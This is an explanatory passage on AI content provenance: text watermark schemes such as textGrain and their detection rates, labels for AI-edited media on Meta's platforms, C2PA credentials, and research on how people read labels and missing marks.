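A green-list scheme might triple the odds of a green token over a red one. If the model is evenly split between a green and a red word, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 75%. But if the correct red word leads by 999 to 1, the scheme only reduces that lead to 333 to 1. The model still writes the red word 99.7% of the time, so that token gives a detector almost no evidence of a watermark.

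*Entropy* measures this freedom. An even choice between two words has an entropy of one bit, while a choice with odds of 999 to 1 has about 0.011 bits, so it takes nearly 90 such lopsided choices to offer as much freedom as one even choice. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, proves that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it takes away from the model's choice. Better engineering can only bring a scheme closer to this limit.

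Computer code and mathematical derivations leave little room for a watermark because most of their tokens are forced. A program breaks, for example, if a bracket is missing. Comments in the code allow more choice of words, so they can carry some of the watermark. Proofreading also leaves little room, because when Claude corrects an essay's grammar, only the words it changes can carry the watermark, and these may be too few to detect.

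### textGrain

OpenAI introduced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in response to the EU's AI Act. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, were to start marking eligible text in the EU within weeks. Companies that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

The design addresses a weakness of Gumbel-max. Once the key and the preceding words are fixed, Gumbel-max always picks the same token, so a user who asks for five different answers to the same prompt may get the same answer each time. textGrain lets OpenAI set an *entropy budget* β, the average share of the model's randomness that the key may replace. At β = 0 the text carries no mark, and higher values give a stronger mark and less variety.

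机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, reproduces an example from OpenAI's technical report. After "The morning was", the model gives six words these probabilities: warm 0.30, cold 0.25, mild 0.15, and calm, sunny and bright 0.10 each. The key sorts them into blocks, and the program works out new probabilities for the blocks within the budget:

| Block | Probability from the model | Probability under this key |
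|---|---|---|
| warm, calm | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| cold, sunny | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| mild, bright | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The program draws a block and then a word from it, keeping the words' original proportions within each block. This raises the chance of "cold" from 25% to about 49% and lowers the chance of "warm" from 30% to 3%. Another key would favour other blocks, and the changes cancel out when averaged over all keys. The program still draws at random, so its answers can vary even with the same key.

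OpenAI's detector found about 80% of watermarked psychology passages of 200 tokens and 95% of those of 400 tokens, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, puts those lengths at roughly 150 and 300 words. OpenAI described its results for mathematics as "substantially lower".

The 17% in Rijo's headline comes from a test on 400-token texts in which synonyms replaced some of the words. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) reports that the detector found 92% of the texts before any replacement, 66% after a tenth of the words had changed, and 17% after a quarter had.

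Replacing a quarter of the words does so much damage because the detector has to recreate the key's preferences from the preceding words, so each replaced word also spoils the evidence from the words after it. If a scheme looks back three tokens, as TextSeal2 does in Meta's illustration, a token counts only when it and the three before it are all unchanged. That is true of 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of positions when a quarter of the tokens are replaced at random, and 66% when a tenth are.

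Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, show that textGrain also has a theoretical disadvantage here. They consider a text of *n* tokens in which only a fraction *n*^(−*p*) still carry the mark after editing, and in which the model's uncertainty about each token is about *n*^(−*q*). The signal adds up to roughly *n* × *n*^(−*p*) × *n*^(−*q*) and the chance fluctuations to roughly √*n*, so in long texts the signal exceeds the fluctuations only if *p* + *q* is below ½. They prove that no detector can do better with textGrain in its basic form, while Gumbel-max remains detectable as long as 2*p* + *q* is below 1. The two conditions are the same when the model chooses its words freely (*q* = 0) but differ for predictable text, so textGrain performs worst on text that is both predictable and heavily edited. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute this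 to the limited number of options that textGrain computes at each step rather than to the entropy loss itself, since a toy scheme they construct does better with the same entropy loss.

On unedited text, textGrain compares well with its competitors. Sander and colleagues tested several schemes on 200-token answers from a small open model, at equal variety and a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. Detection rates were 89% for both textGrain and SynthID-Text, and 91% for Meta's own TextSeal2. textGrain scored higher here than in OpenAI's test despite the stricter rate, so a detection figure means little without the model, the subject and the settings.

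Detection also depends heavily on how a company runs its model. Many providers speed up generation with a small model that drafts several tokens for the large one to check. When the large model rejects a draft, the replacement token may lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. With drafting, in Meta's standard set-up, the detection rate fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain. OpenAI's own procedure raised textGrain's rate to 84% but slowed generation somewhat, and TextSeal2 reached 89%. On 2 December 2026, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reported detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1% for a new watermark and detector that also work with drafting.

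OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use the textGrain detector, which reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and nothing about the user or the prompt. The company said it restricted access because the detector could miss watermarks or produce false positives. Xiang Li, the first author of the technical report, gave 樊 another reason, which was that an attacker with unlimited access could keep rewording and resubmitting a text until the detector no longer found a watermark. The restriction also prevents teachers and editors from checking suspicious texts. Meta's design offers a compromise in which the company publishes one of two keys, so that anyone can run a weaker test, and keeps the other for the full test.

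### What a detected watermark proves

Suppose an organisation with access checks 10,000 texts of 200 tokens, and 1,000 of them carry the textGrain watermark. At the rates for psychology passages, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 watermarked texts | 800 | 200 |
| 9,000 other texts | 90 | 8,910 |

About one flag in ten is wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 1%. As with calibrated authentication, the share of wrong flags depends on how many of the texts are watermarked. If only 100 of the 10,000 texts were watermarked, there would be 80 correct flags and 99 false ones. A university that punished students based on a flag alone would punish some who had never used ChatGPT.

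The same figures are more useful for estimating how much of a collection came from OpenAI's models. If *m* is the share of watermarked texts, the detector should flag 0.80*m* + 0.01(1 − *m*) of the total. It flagged 890 of 10,000, or 8.9%, so *m* is 10%, which is correct. Nobody has to decide which flags were false. Susser and colleagues favour this use and compare it to testing wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident. The estimate depends on knowing the detection rate. If rewording had cut that rate to 40% without anyone noticing, the detector would flag 490 texts and the formula would give a share of about 5%.

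A correct flag shows that a particular provider's model probably produced or processed the text, but not how much of it the model wrote. Anthropic concedes that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a person writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the English version will carry the watermark throughout because Claude chose every word.

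The watermark also doesn't show whether the content is true. An accurate summary of the flood damage and an invented one would carry the same watermark if they came from the same model. The mark doesn't identify who asked for the text either. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to keep user information out of their text watermarks, although a payload like SynthID-O's has room for a customer number.

Each detector also recognises only marks made with its own key. Anthropic's detector can find evidence of Claude's involvement but cannot show whether ChatGPT wrote a text.

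### Models that anyone can download

All these schemes work only if whoever runs the model cooperates. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add the watermark before the user sees the result. But some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that a model learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model themselves.

The weights of a language model produce only the probabilities for the next token. Separate software then draws the token and can add a watermark as it does so, but people who run the model themselves choose that software. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced in 2024 that SynthID-Text would become available in a popular open-source library for running such models, where using the watermark is optional. A person who wants to pass off generated text as human has no reason to use it and can choose an ordinary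 random draw instead.

The same is true of pictures, where the encoder is a separate program that runs after the generator. Gowal and colleagues say one advantage of their approach is that developers can easily turn the watermark on or off. Google controls that setting on its own servers, but users control it when they run the generator on a home computer.

Researchers have also tried to build the watermark into the model's weights, so that every copy would produce marked output without extra software. Users could still retrain the model to remove the watermark, and no such design can stop someone who knows how to train their own unmarked model.

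Li expects textGrain mainly to catch people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged. Labels on pictures are similarly limited. If the person at home made the flood picture with Google's generator and posted it unchanged, SynthID would very probably identify it. If they used a downloaded model and left out the watermark encoder, the picture would contain no mark to detect.

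## Edited and mixed media: where neither category fits

The flood pictures so far have been easy to sort because a camera recorded one and a generator produced the other. Many items are harder to sort because software alters real recordings and people rework what machines produce. Young and colleagues expect such mixtures to eventually make up most media.

### Six hard examples

Suppose the newspaper's coverage of the flood includes these six items:

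| Item | What a capture signature shows | What an AI label shows | What the audience needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone picture of the street, merged from several exposures | A recognised phone produced the file | Normally there is no label | Whether the merging changed anything important |
| A long zoom shot of a car, sharpened by an AI model | A recognised phone produced the file | AI altered the picture, if the phone records that step | Which details the model guessed |
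| A news photograph with one object erased by an AI tool | The camera's signature no longer matches, though the editing software can add its own | AI altered the picture | What the object was |
| A real interview with the mayor, with a machine-translated voice | The original recording is intact, if the newspaper still has it | The voice is synthetic | Whether the translation is faithful |
| A resident's essay, polished by a chatbot | Nothing, because no device captured the essay | AI produced or processed the text | Whether the facts are right, and who checked them |
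| A staged scene, honestly photographed | A recognised camera took the picture | There is no label, which is correct | That someone staged the scene |

A phone photographing a flooded street merges exposures so that a bright sky and a dark doorway both come out clearly. If someone wades past between two exposures, the software has to use one position or the other, so the photo may combine moments a fraction of a second apart. That could matter to an investigator working out exactly where two people stood when a wall collapsed, though not to a reader who only wants to know whether the street flooded.

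The zoom shot is more troublesome. Simple sharpening raises the contrast along edges already in the picture, but an AI model can fill in detail that the lens never resolved, such as the characters on a number plate. The picture is then poor evidence of whose car was under water, though it is still good evidence that a car was. A signature or label for the whole file cannot show this, because the picture's reliability varies between its parts and depends on what the viewer wants to learn from it.

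The label for an erased object would be the same whether the editor removed a speck of dust or a rescue boat. In the interview, the mayor never spoke the English words, so a label for synthetic audio is accurate, but a viewer may take it to mean that the interview never happened. The label would also be the same for a careful translation and one that reverses the mayor's meaning.

A staged scene can mislead viewers even when both strategies work as intended. If a television reporter kneels in a roadside ditch to make the water look chest-deep, the picture has a valid signature and needs no AI label, but it still misleads viewers about the water's depth.

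### Meta's "Made with AI" labels

Meta introduced its AI labels partly because of a misleading video that had been edited without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate touching. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip did not break the rule on manipulated media because the rule covered only AI alterations. The Board recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it.

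In May 2024 Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label when uploaders disclosed AI use or when its systems found a standard AI indicator in an image file. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by the photography site PetaPixel in which using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" triggered the label. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a basketball picture he had shot on film 40 years earlier. He suspected that using Adobe's cropping tool and flattening the image had triggered it, according to The Verge's *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*.

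In July 2024, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info". The new label was meant to cover content made or edited with AI tools, according to Meta's own case study, summarised in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new wording was accurate for more pictures only because it told viewers less.

That September, Meta kept the label on posts with AI-generated pictures but moved it into the post's menu for AI-edited ones. Data Phoenix's *Meta is relocating the AI info label in AI-edited or modified images* objected that the "edited" category still treated a photograph with a new aspect ratio like one with people added to it. Hiding the label in a menu was reasonable for a change of aspect ratio but risky for added people.

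### How Meta labels edits now

On 2 December 2026, Meta extended its labelling requirement from realistic video and audio to realistic still images. According to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, a picture needs a label if someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo". Meta exempts minor AI edits such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction. It stops recommending unlabelled realistic AI posts until the creator adds a label or wins a review.

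Instagram notifies creators before they post if it detects signs of AI, and names the tool responsible when that information is available. A "camera capture" label now marks pictures taken with Instagram's own camera. Meta therefore marks both ends of the range from camera capture to AI, but most ordinary edited photographs fall between them and get neither label.

The written rule concerns how much AI changed, but the detection system checks for signals that an AI tool was used at all. Meta explains on a help page that even resizing a picture or changing its colour with an AI tool may leave such a signal in the file, and that its systems use these signals to decide whether to add a label. A colour correction can therefore be exempt under the rule and still trigger the detection system.

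Complaints from a few months before the change fit this explanation. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) cites users who said that removing a background in the design program Canva triggered the label, while generated pictures went unlabelled. Meta's list of minor edits includes blurring a background but not removing one, so even now it is unclear whether such a label would be a mistake. Instagram conceded in the December announcement that "our systems may not always get this right" (quoted in Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026).

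Meta uses a finer scale for advertisements made with its own AI tools. It adds no notice for resizing or colour correction. If AI created or materially changed the advertisement, Meta puts a notice in a menu, or beside the word "Sponsored" if the picture contains a photorealistic person made by AI. The scale takes account of what the picture shows as well as how much AI did. But a fake charity's advertisement with an AI-generated picture of an empty flooded street would have its notice only in the menu.

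### Machine involvement and deception

*Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) argues that such labels confuse whether AI was used with whether somebody is trying to deceive. When a platform turns a hidden watermark into a visible "AI-generated" label, audiences may take the label as a judgement on the item's accuracy. But a health agency can use AI to produce accurate advice, and a person can write a damaging lie without it.

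They also argue that the label assumes a clear division of labour between people and AI, which often doesn't exist. In one example, a newsroom uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, and editors then choose, rewrite and check the material. It is unclear whether a label on the article would refer to the transcript, the summaries or the headline. In another, an artist generates a first sketch and paints over it by hand. The finished work counts as AI-generated despite the painting if the watermark survives, and carries no record of the AI's part if it doesn't.

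One real case is *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under the invented name Jianwei Xun. He later revealed that ChatGPT and Claude had produced some of the text, which he had edited and combined with his own, and argued that nobody could now say clearly who wrote what. The resident's polished essay is a milder case, but there too a watermark detector could not show how much of the text the chatbot wrote.

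Germani and Spitale want a short statement of how a work was made instead of a label. A scientific paper might state that AI helped with editing and formatting and that the authors reviewed everything. Readers would know what kind of help the authors had and who answers for the claims. Germani and Spitale would keep watermarks for bots and spam, where nobody works on the individual item. They accept that written statements cannot cover billions of posts.

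They consider the objection that labels deter deception. They reply that labels may discourage careless deceivers, but that labelling also casts suspicion on honest users of AI and makes unlabelled items look safe. Another objection is that the public wants to know when someone has used AI. They answer that people really want to know what the AI did and whether anyone checked the result. This is plausible, but they cite no survey to support it. In an announcement that Hutchinson quotes, Instagram says users want to know whether realistic content was made with AI, but it gives no figures either.

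The critique is more convincing for essays than for photographs. A reader can check an essay's sources and reasoning without knowing who chose the words. People believe a picture of a flooded street because they assume a camera took it, and they lose that reason if a generator made it. Even if the person who made the picture did not mean to deceive anyone, a viewer trying to find out whether the street flooded still needs to know where the picture came from.

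A process statement also depends on its writer's honesty and knowledge. Someone who would strip a label from a fake can just as easily write a false statement. Colamedici disclosed the AI's role in *Hypnocracy* only after publication. Honest people can leave things out too because, as Young and colleagues point out, photo applications sometimes apply AI touch-ups without the user realising it.

### An edit history or a kept original

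C2PA's format allows an edit history in which each program adds a signed entry for what it did, which can include changes the user never noticed. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites also show where in the picture the changes are, which C2PA calls the *region of interest*, and include a thumbnail of the earlier version when possible. For the news photograph, a reader would see a box around the altered patch of water and, in the thumbnail, the boat that used to be there. The same display would show how little had changed in a real photograph that someone had given a trivial AI edit to make it look fake.

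The history works only if every program used on the file supports it and the platform preserves the record. Since a full record won't fit in a social media feed, Young and colleagues suggest letting users download it or open it in another tool. A viewer then has to open it, understand the entries and decide which matter.

Few people take even the first of these steps. By Meta's count, Instagram displayed the "AI info" label over a trillion times between 1 and 29 October 2024, and users clicked on it or interacted with it in some other way over 60 million times. That is about six actions per 100,000 displays. On Threads, Meta's smaller text-based network, the rate was about one in 300. Meta counts a display whenever the label appears on the screen, so many of these labels probably went unnoticed, and people may look more closely at a picture that matters to them. Still, a history that people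 must click to see will mostly serve journalists, fact-checkers and the unusually curious.

The other repair is to keep the original and show it beside the edited version, as Apple Reference Image does for photographs. Gregory describes how owners can switch between the two on the phone, and Apple has promised the same for other companies' viewing software. The reference image still contains anything the owner erased from the ordinary photograph. The comparison shows the combined effect of all the edits, so viewers don't have to trust the editing software or know which tools the owner used.

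Comparing an edited image with the original takes less technical knowledge than reading a list of edits, but the viewer has to look carefully. A new crop or warmer colours can change the whole picture without changing its meaning, while a missing face in a crowd is easy to overlook. Viewers also can't tell from the comparison why someone made a change. An editor may have blurred a child's face to protect the child, and publishing the original would undo that protection.

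Keeping the original is useful for more than photographs. The newspaper can publish the mayor's untranslated interview so that people who know the language can check the translation, though everyone else has to rely on them. An edit history would show that a translation tool had processed the interview, but not whether the translation was any good. The resident can also keep the draft of the essay from before the chatbot polished it.

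### What better labelling could fix

Some of these errors are ordinary mistakes. Souza's film photograph should not have carried a "Made with AI" label, and under Meta's present rule a colour correction should not trigger one. A realistic generated picture should not go unlabelled. Better detectors and metadata that records how much an AI tool changed would reduce such errors without requiring Meta to change its categories.

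Even with perfect detection, a yes-or-no label on the translated interview may mislead people. AI did produce the mayor's English voice, so the interview would have to be labelled as AI-generated. The sharpened image of the car and the polished essay also need a description of what the software did, because its contribution is a matter of degree.

Exempting minor edits helps, but someone still has to decide which edits are minor. The size of the altered area is a poor guide, because an erased rescue boat may take up far less of the picture than a colour-corrected sky. With an edit history or the original image, viewers can decide for themselves whether each picture's edits are minor.

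The picture of the reporter in the ditch poses a different problem, because it doesn't mix real and synthetic material. Its edit history would be empty, and the original would look the same. To learn how deep the water was, viewers would need a wider shot or an account from someone who was there.

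## What people may infer from a missing mark

The picture of the reporter in the ditch rightly has no AI label, because it wasn't made with AI. But viewers who see it in a feed where other pictures are labelled may take the missing label as a sign that it isn't misleading. How much they can safely infer depends on which kind of mark the feed uses and how many pictures get one.

### A feed of 1,000 images

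Suppose a feed holds 1,000 images, 300 of them synthetic and 700 captured by cameras. If the feed uses no marks, an image picked at random has a 30% chance of being synthetic.

Now suppose the feed labels only synthetic images. *Coverage* is the share of relevant items that still carry a readable mark where people see them. At 70% coverage, 210 of the 300 synthetic images have a readable label. The other 90 make up 11% of the 790 unlabelled images. At 95% coverage, only 15 of the 715 unlabelled images are synthetic, or 2%.

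If the feed instead certifies 5% of its captured images, 965 images remain uncertified. The 300 synthetic images make up 31% of these, hardly more than their 30% share of the whole feed. If it certifies 95%, they make up 300 of the 335 uncertified images, or 90%.

| Coverage | Synthetic share of unlabelled images (labels only) | Synthetic share of uncertified images (certificates only) |
|---|---|---|
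| 5% | 285 of 985 (29%) | 300 of 965 (31%) |
| 50% | 150 of 850 (18%) | 300 of 650 (46%) |
| 70% | 90 of 790 (11%) | 300 of 510 (59%) |
| 95% | 15 of 715 (2%) | 300 of 335 (90%) |

Viewers have reason to trust an unmarked image more under a labelling scheme and less under a certification scheme. If a scheme covers a fraction *c* of the images it is meant to mark, labels multiply the odds that an unmarked image is synthetic by 1 − *c*, and certificates divide those odds by 1 − *c*. Labels on only 5% of synthetic images would therefore change the odds by about 5%, as would certificates on only 5% of captured images.

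Labelling is likely to start with wider coverage than certification, because a few companies can label the output of popular generators by changing their own software, while certification has to spread through the world's cameras. Even when half of all captured images have certificates, an image without one is about as likely to be real as synthetic. A missing certificate is strong evidence that an image is synthetic only when nearly every real picture has one.

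A feed can also use both marks. If labels covered 95% of synthetic images and certificates covered 95% of authentic ones, only 50 images would have no mark, and 15 of them would be synthetic. That is 30%, the same share as in the whole feed, so viewers could infer nothing from a missing mark, although far fewer images would be in doubt.

### When deceivers choose unmarked tools

These figures are based on the assumption that marks go missing at random, which is unrealistic. Suppose 50 of the 300 synthetic images come from people who want to pass them off as photographs. These people use a downloaded model without a watermark, or strip the label. The other 250 come from people who don't mind a label.

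At 70% coverage, then, all 210 labels are on harmless images, and the 90 unlabelled synthetic images include all 50 deceptive ones. Labelling has cut the synthetic share of unlabelled images from 30% to 11%, but deceptive images make up 6.3% of them, compared with 5% of the whole feed. If every harmless synthetic image had a label, the deceptive ones would make up 50 of the 750 unlabelled images, or 6.7%. Labels therefore help viewers judge whether a typical unlabelled image came from a camera, but they don't protect viewers from deception.

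How often certificates are missing also depends on the source. If a press agency signs nearly everything it publishes, a missing certificate is a reason to doubt a picture under its name, but not one from a bystander with a ten-year-old phone. Viewers who know the source can allow for this, but on social media people rarely know what device took a picture, and a forger can always claim to have used an old phone.

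### The implied truth effect

Before AI labels became common, psychologists measured this kind of inference using fact-checking warnings. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (*The Implied Truth Effect*, 2020) found that when some false headlines carry warnings, the headlines without warnings seem more believable to people, including the false ones.

Their mathematical model shows that this can be rational. A reader starts with some idea of how likely a headline is to be true, how often fact-checkers examine headlines, and how often they get them wrong. If checkers might have flagged the headline had it been false, the lack of a flag is evidence, perhaps weak, that it is true.

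In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans each rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the other group, they averaged 0.187 with a warning and 0.229 without one. True headlines averaged 0.530 in the group without warnings and 0.542 in the other. The warnings therefore raised ratings of unmarked headlines by about a third as much as they lowered ratings of marked ones. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% answered that checkers had verified the headline.

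In a second experiment, which used a much more noticeable red "FALSE" stamp, 1,568 social media users said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three quarters of the false headlines were stamped, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. The stamps still reduced the overall rate for false headlines to about 21%. If both effects stayed the same size, though, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would increase the overall rate. In practice, the increase would probably be smaller, because readers who know that checkers examine few headlines have less reason to trust an unstamped one.

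A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true headlines. In this group the implied truth effect disappeared, and people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than those who saw no stamps. This roughly matches the feed arithmetic, because a missing stamp carries no information when the same share of true and false headlines have stamps.

### Belief in images without an AI label

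A fact-checking warning is about whether a claim is true, while an AI label is about how a picture was made. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested whether AI labels have a similar side effect. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and asked whether the events had happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, worded either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

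Labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations, whichever wording people saw. Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. This is a small rise, given that labelling reduced the share of AI pictures among the unlabelled ones from a half to a third. However, participants did not know those shares, so they could not be expected to work out exactly how much their belief should rise.

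When Pawelczyk and colleagues looked at unlabelled real photographs separately, they found a significant increase in belief. For unlabelled AI pictures, the increase was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The study was too small to establish whether the two increases really differ. If they do, part of the side effect is welcome, because people should believe real photographs.

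In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found a less welcome effect by testing a picture's origin separately from the truth of its caption. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 posts, covering every combination of human-made or AI-generated picture and true or false claim. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and some saw a third of the posts mislabelled.

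With labels in the feed, people were slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated with AI pictures, judging them correctly 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But they also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

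In the flood example, someone might post a photograph of an old flood and claim it shows this morning's. The picture has no AI label, so a viewer correctly concludes that a camera probably took it, but then mistakenly treats this as support for the caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that labels draw people's attention to AI and away from older tricks such as false captions. Their experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

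The size of this side effect is still unclear, even from studies with larger samples. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled synthetic images, but its analysis suggests that this was because seeing labels on other images had two opposing effects that cancelled out. It made unlabelled images seem more authentic, but it also made people more sceptical of images in general. Which effect is stronger could easily depend on how many labels people see and how much they already worry about AI.

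People also interpret a label in context. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed them either to a person or to AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles.

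The evidence that labels make people more careful about labelled items is weaker for text than for pictures. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on an experiment with 1,601 Americans. The Debrief reported on a study of more than 400 people in which AI labels on science posts made misinformation seem more credible and accurate information less so. Labelling text may therefore have side effects on how people judge unlabelled items, with little of the intended benefit.

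### How people read credentials

Experiments on authenticity marks are fewer, and most measure trust in the marked item. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports an experiment from late 2024 in which Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed previews of news articles to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. The pictures had no credentials, a small Content Credentials logo, basic details of the source, or a full panel with the edit history. Credentials made the pictures seem more credible and increased trust in the news outlet.

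That is good news for publishers, but it doesn't show that credentials help people judge pictures more accurately. The experiment included no AI-generated pictures, so it couldn't test whether participants would spot them. Trattner and colleagues also filled in some missing provenance details themselves, and participants couldn't tell which ones. The three articles in each set had the same level of credentials, so participants did not have to compare marked and unmarked pictures side by side.

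The closest evidence on that comparison comes from Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They had 595 people in the United States and Britain rate posts in an imitation Twitter feed, and then rate the same posts again with provenance information added. In about half of the feeds, some items had provenance marked "incomplete" or "invalid". These are the average changes, on five-point scales, for honest items whose claims were accurate:

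| Provenance shown | Change in trust | Change in belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |

The honest items were no less accurate than before, and Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with that of the picture. They also found that people trusted an item with normal provenance 0.08 points more when other items in the feed had faulty records than when every record was normal.

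This is only indirect evidence about missing certificates, because an "incomplete" notice, unlike a blank space, draws attention to a problem. Each item also kept the same status in every mixed feed, so the figures for faulty records depend on a few particular posts. But the size of the drop suggests that platforms should be very careful about showing a notice such as "no credentials found".

A mark can also fail because people don't notice or believe it. For *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California, with either a real news agency photograph or a closely matched AI picture. Of those who saw the real photograph, 47.2% said AI had generated it when it had no credit, and 42.9% said so when the agency's credit appeared underneath. An ordinary credit is much weaker than a cryptographic certificate,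 but the two look quite similar to a reader who doesn't open the certificate.

People who thought the picture was synthetic were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the outlet's newsletter, even when the picture was real. Adena and colleagues attribute this to the belief. They did not assign beliefs at random, however, so some participants may have suspected the picture because they already distrusted the outlet.

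### The liar's dividend

If nearly half of readers take a real photograph for AI, people caught on camera have an opportunity. The *liar's dividend* is the benefit a person gets by dismissing real evidence as fake. The argument that fakes create such a benefit runs as follows:

1. Convincing fakes exist, and the public knows it.
2. Most viewers cannot tell by looking whether a particular recording is one of them.
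3. Some viewers will therefore believe a false denial, or at least become unsure.
4. The person in the recording gains more from their doubt than they risk by being found out.
5. So people with something to hide will call real recordings fake, and real recordings will lose some of their force.

The first two premises are hard to dispute for still pictures. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the third in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and read invented responses from the politicians. Calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. This worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video.

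The result for video supports the argument as much as it limits it, because it suggests that denial works where people think fabrication is easy. At the time, most people probably still thought video was hard to fake. The experiments predate today's video generators, so they are poor evidence that video is still protected from such denials.

The fourth premise depends on the person and the audience. In September 2025 a reporter asked President Trump about a video of a bag falling from a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI, although the White House press office had already indicated that it was real. He may have been mistaken, but he then said that if something really bad happened, it might be necessary to just blame AI. The contradiction came out within hours because of the press office's earlier response. A bystander whose video shows police violence has no such confirmation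 from the police.

Certification weakens the second premise. If the flood photographer's picture has a valid signature, an official who calls it AI-generated has to explain how a forger obtained the key or photographed a screen. Labelling helps less, because even when nearly all synthetic images are labelled and a missing label is some evidence that a recording is real, an accused person can answer that a forger would have left the label out.

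Certification also gives liars a new argument against every recording that lacks a certificate. They can ask why nobody signed the recording if it is real. This is a bad argument when only 5% of genuine recordings are certified, because most of them would fail the same test, but it starts to sound reasonable when 95% are.

### Genuine evidence without a certificate

*Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, a 2019 report by WITNESS, warns that if audiences come to expect a tick on trustworthy footage, they may dismiss footage from people who own older or modified phones or cannot safely use a signing tool. These are often the people whose footage those in power most want to discredit. Young and colleagues also warn that legitimate media without provenance could be discredited.

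In the feed example, at 95% coverage, the 35 genuine pictures without a certificate sit among 300 synthetic ones, so even a careful viewer would doubt each genuine one. The risk of misjudging genuine pictures also depends on how common fakes are. If only 20 of the 1,000 images were synthetic and 95% of the other 980 had certificates, 49 of the 69 uncertified images would still be genuine, and a viewer who treated a missing certificate as proof of fakery would be wrong about most of them.

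One reply is Gregory's proposal to build signing into every camera. This would leave fewer people without a certificate, but those people would face more suspicion, since their pictures would make up a smaller share of the uncertified ones. The proposal fully solves the problem only if coverage becomes practically universal, and some people will always have good reasons not to sign. An optional mode such as Apple's Reference Image causes less suspicion, because even owners of the newest phones will leave most of their pictures unsigned.

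Somebody else can also vouch for the picture afterwards. Young and colleagues note that a signer can add C2PA provenance to existing media, with statements about its origin and history. A newspaper could check a bystander's flood video against the weather, the buildings and other people's footage, and then sign it. Viewers would then trust the newspaper's investigation instead of the phone's hardware. This works well for videos that newspapers choose to investigate, but bystanders depend on an organisation with the time and will to help.

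Platforms can try to teach viewers that a missing mark means "unknown". For this reason, Young and colleagues recommend media literacy and research on how to display provenance. The "TRUE" stamps tested by Pennycook and colleagues give some grounds for optimism, although people were not entirely neutral about unstamped headlines even when both true and false headlines were clearly marked.

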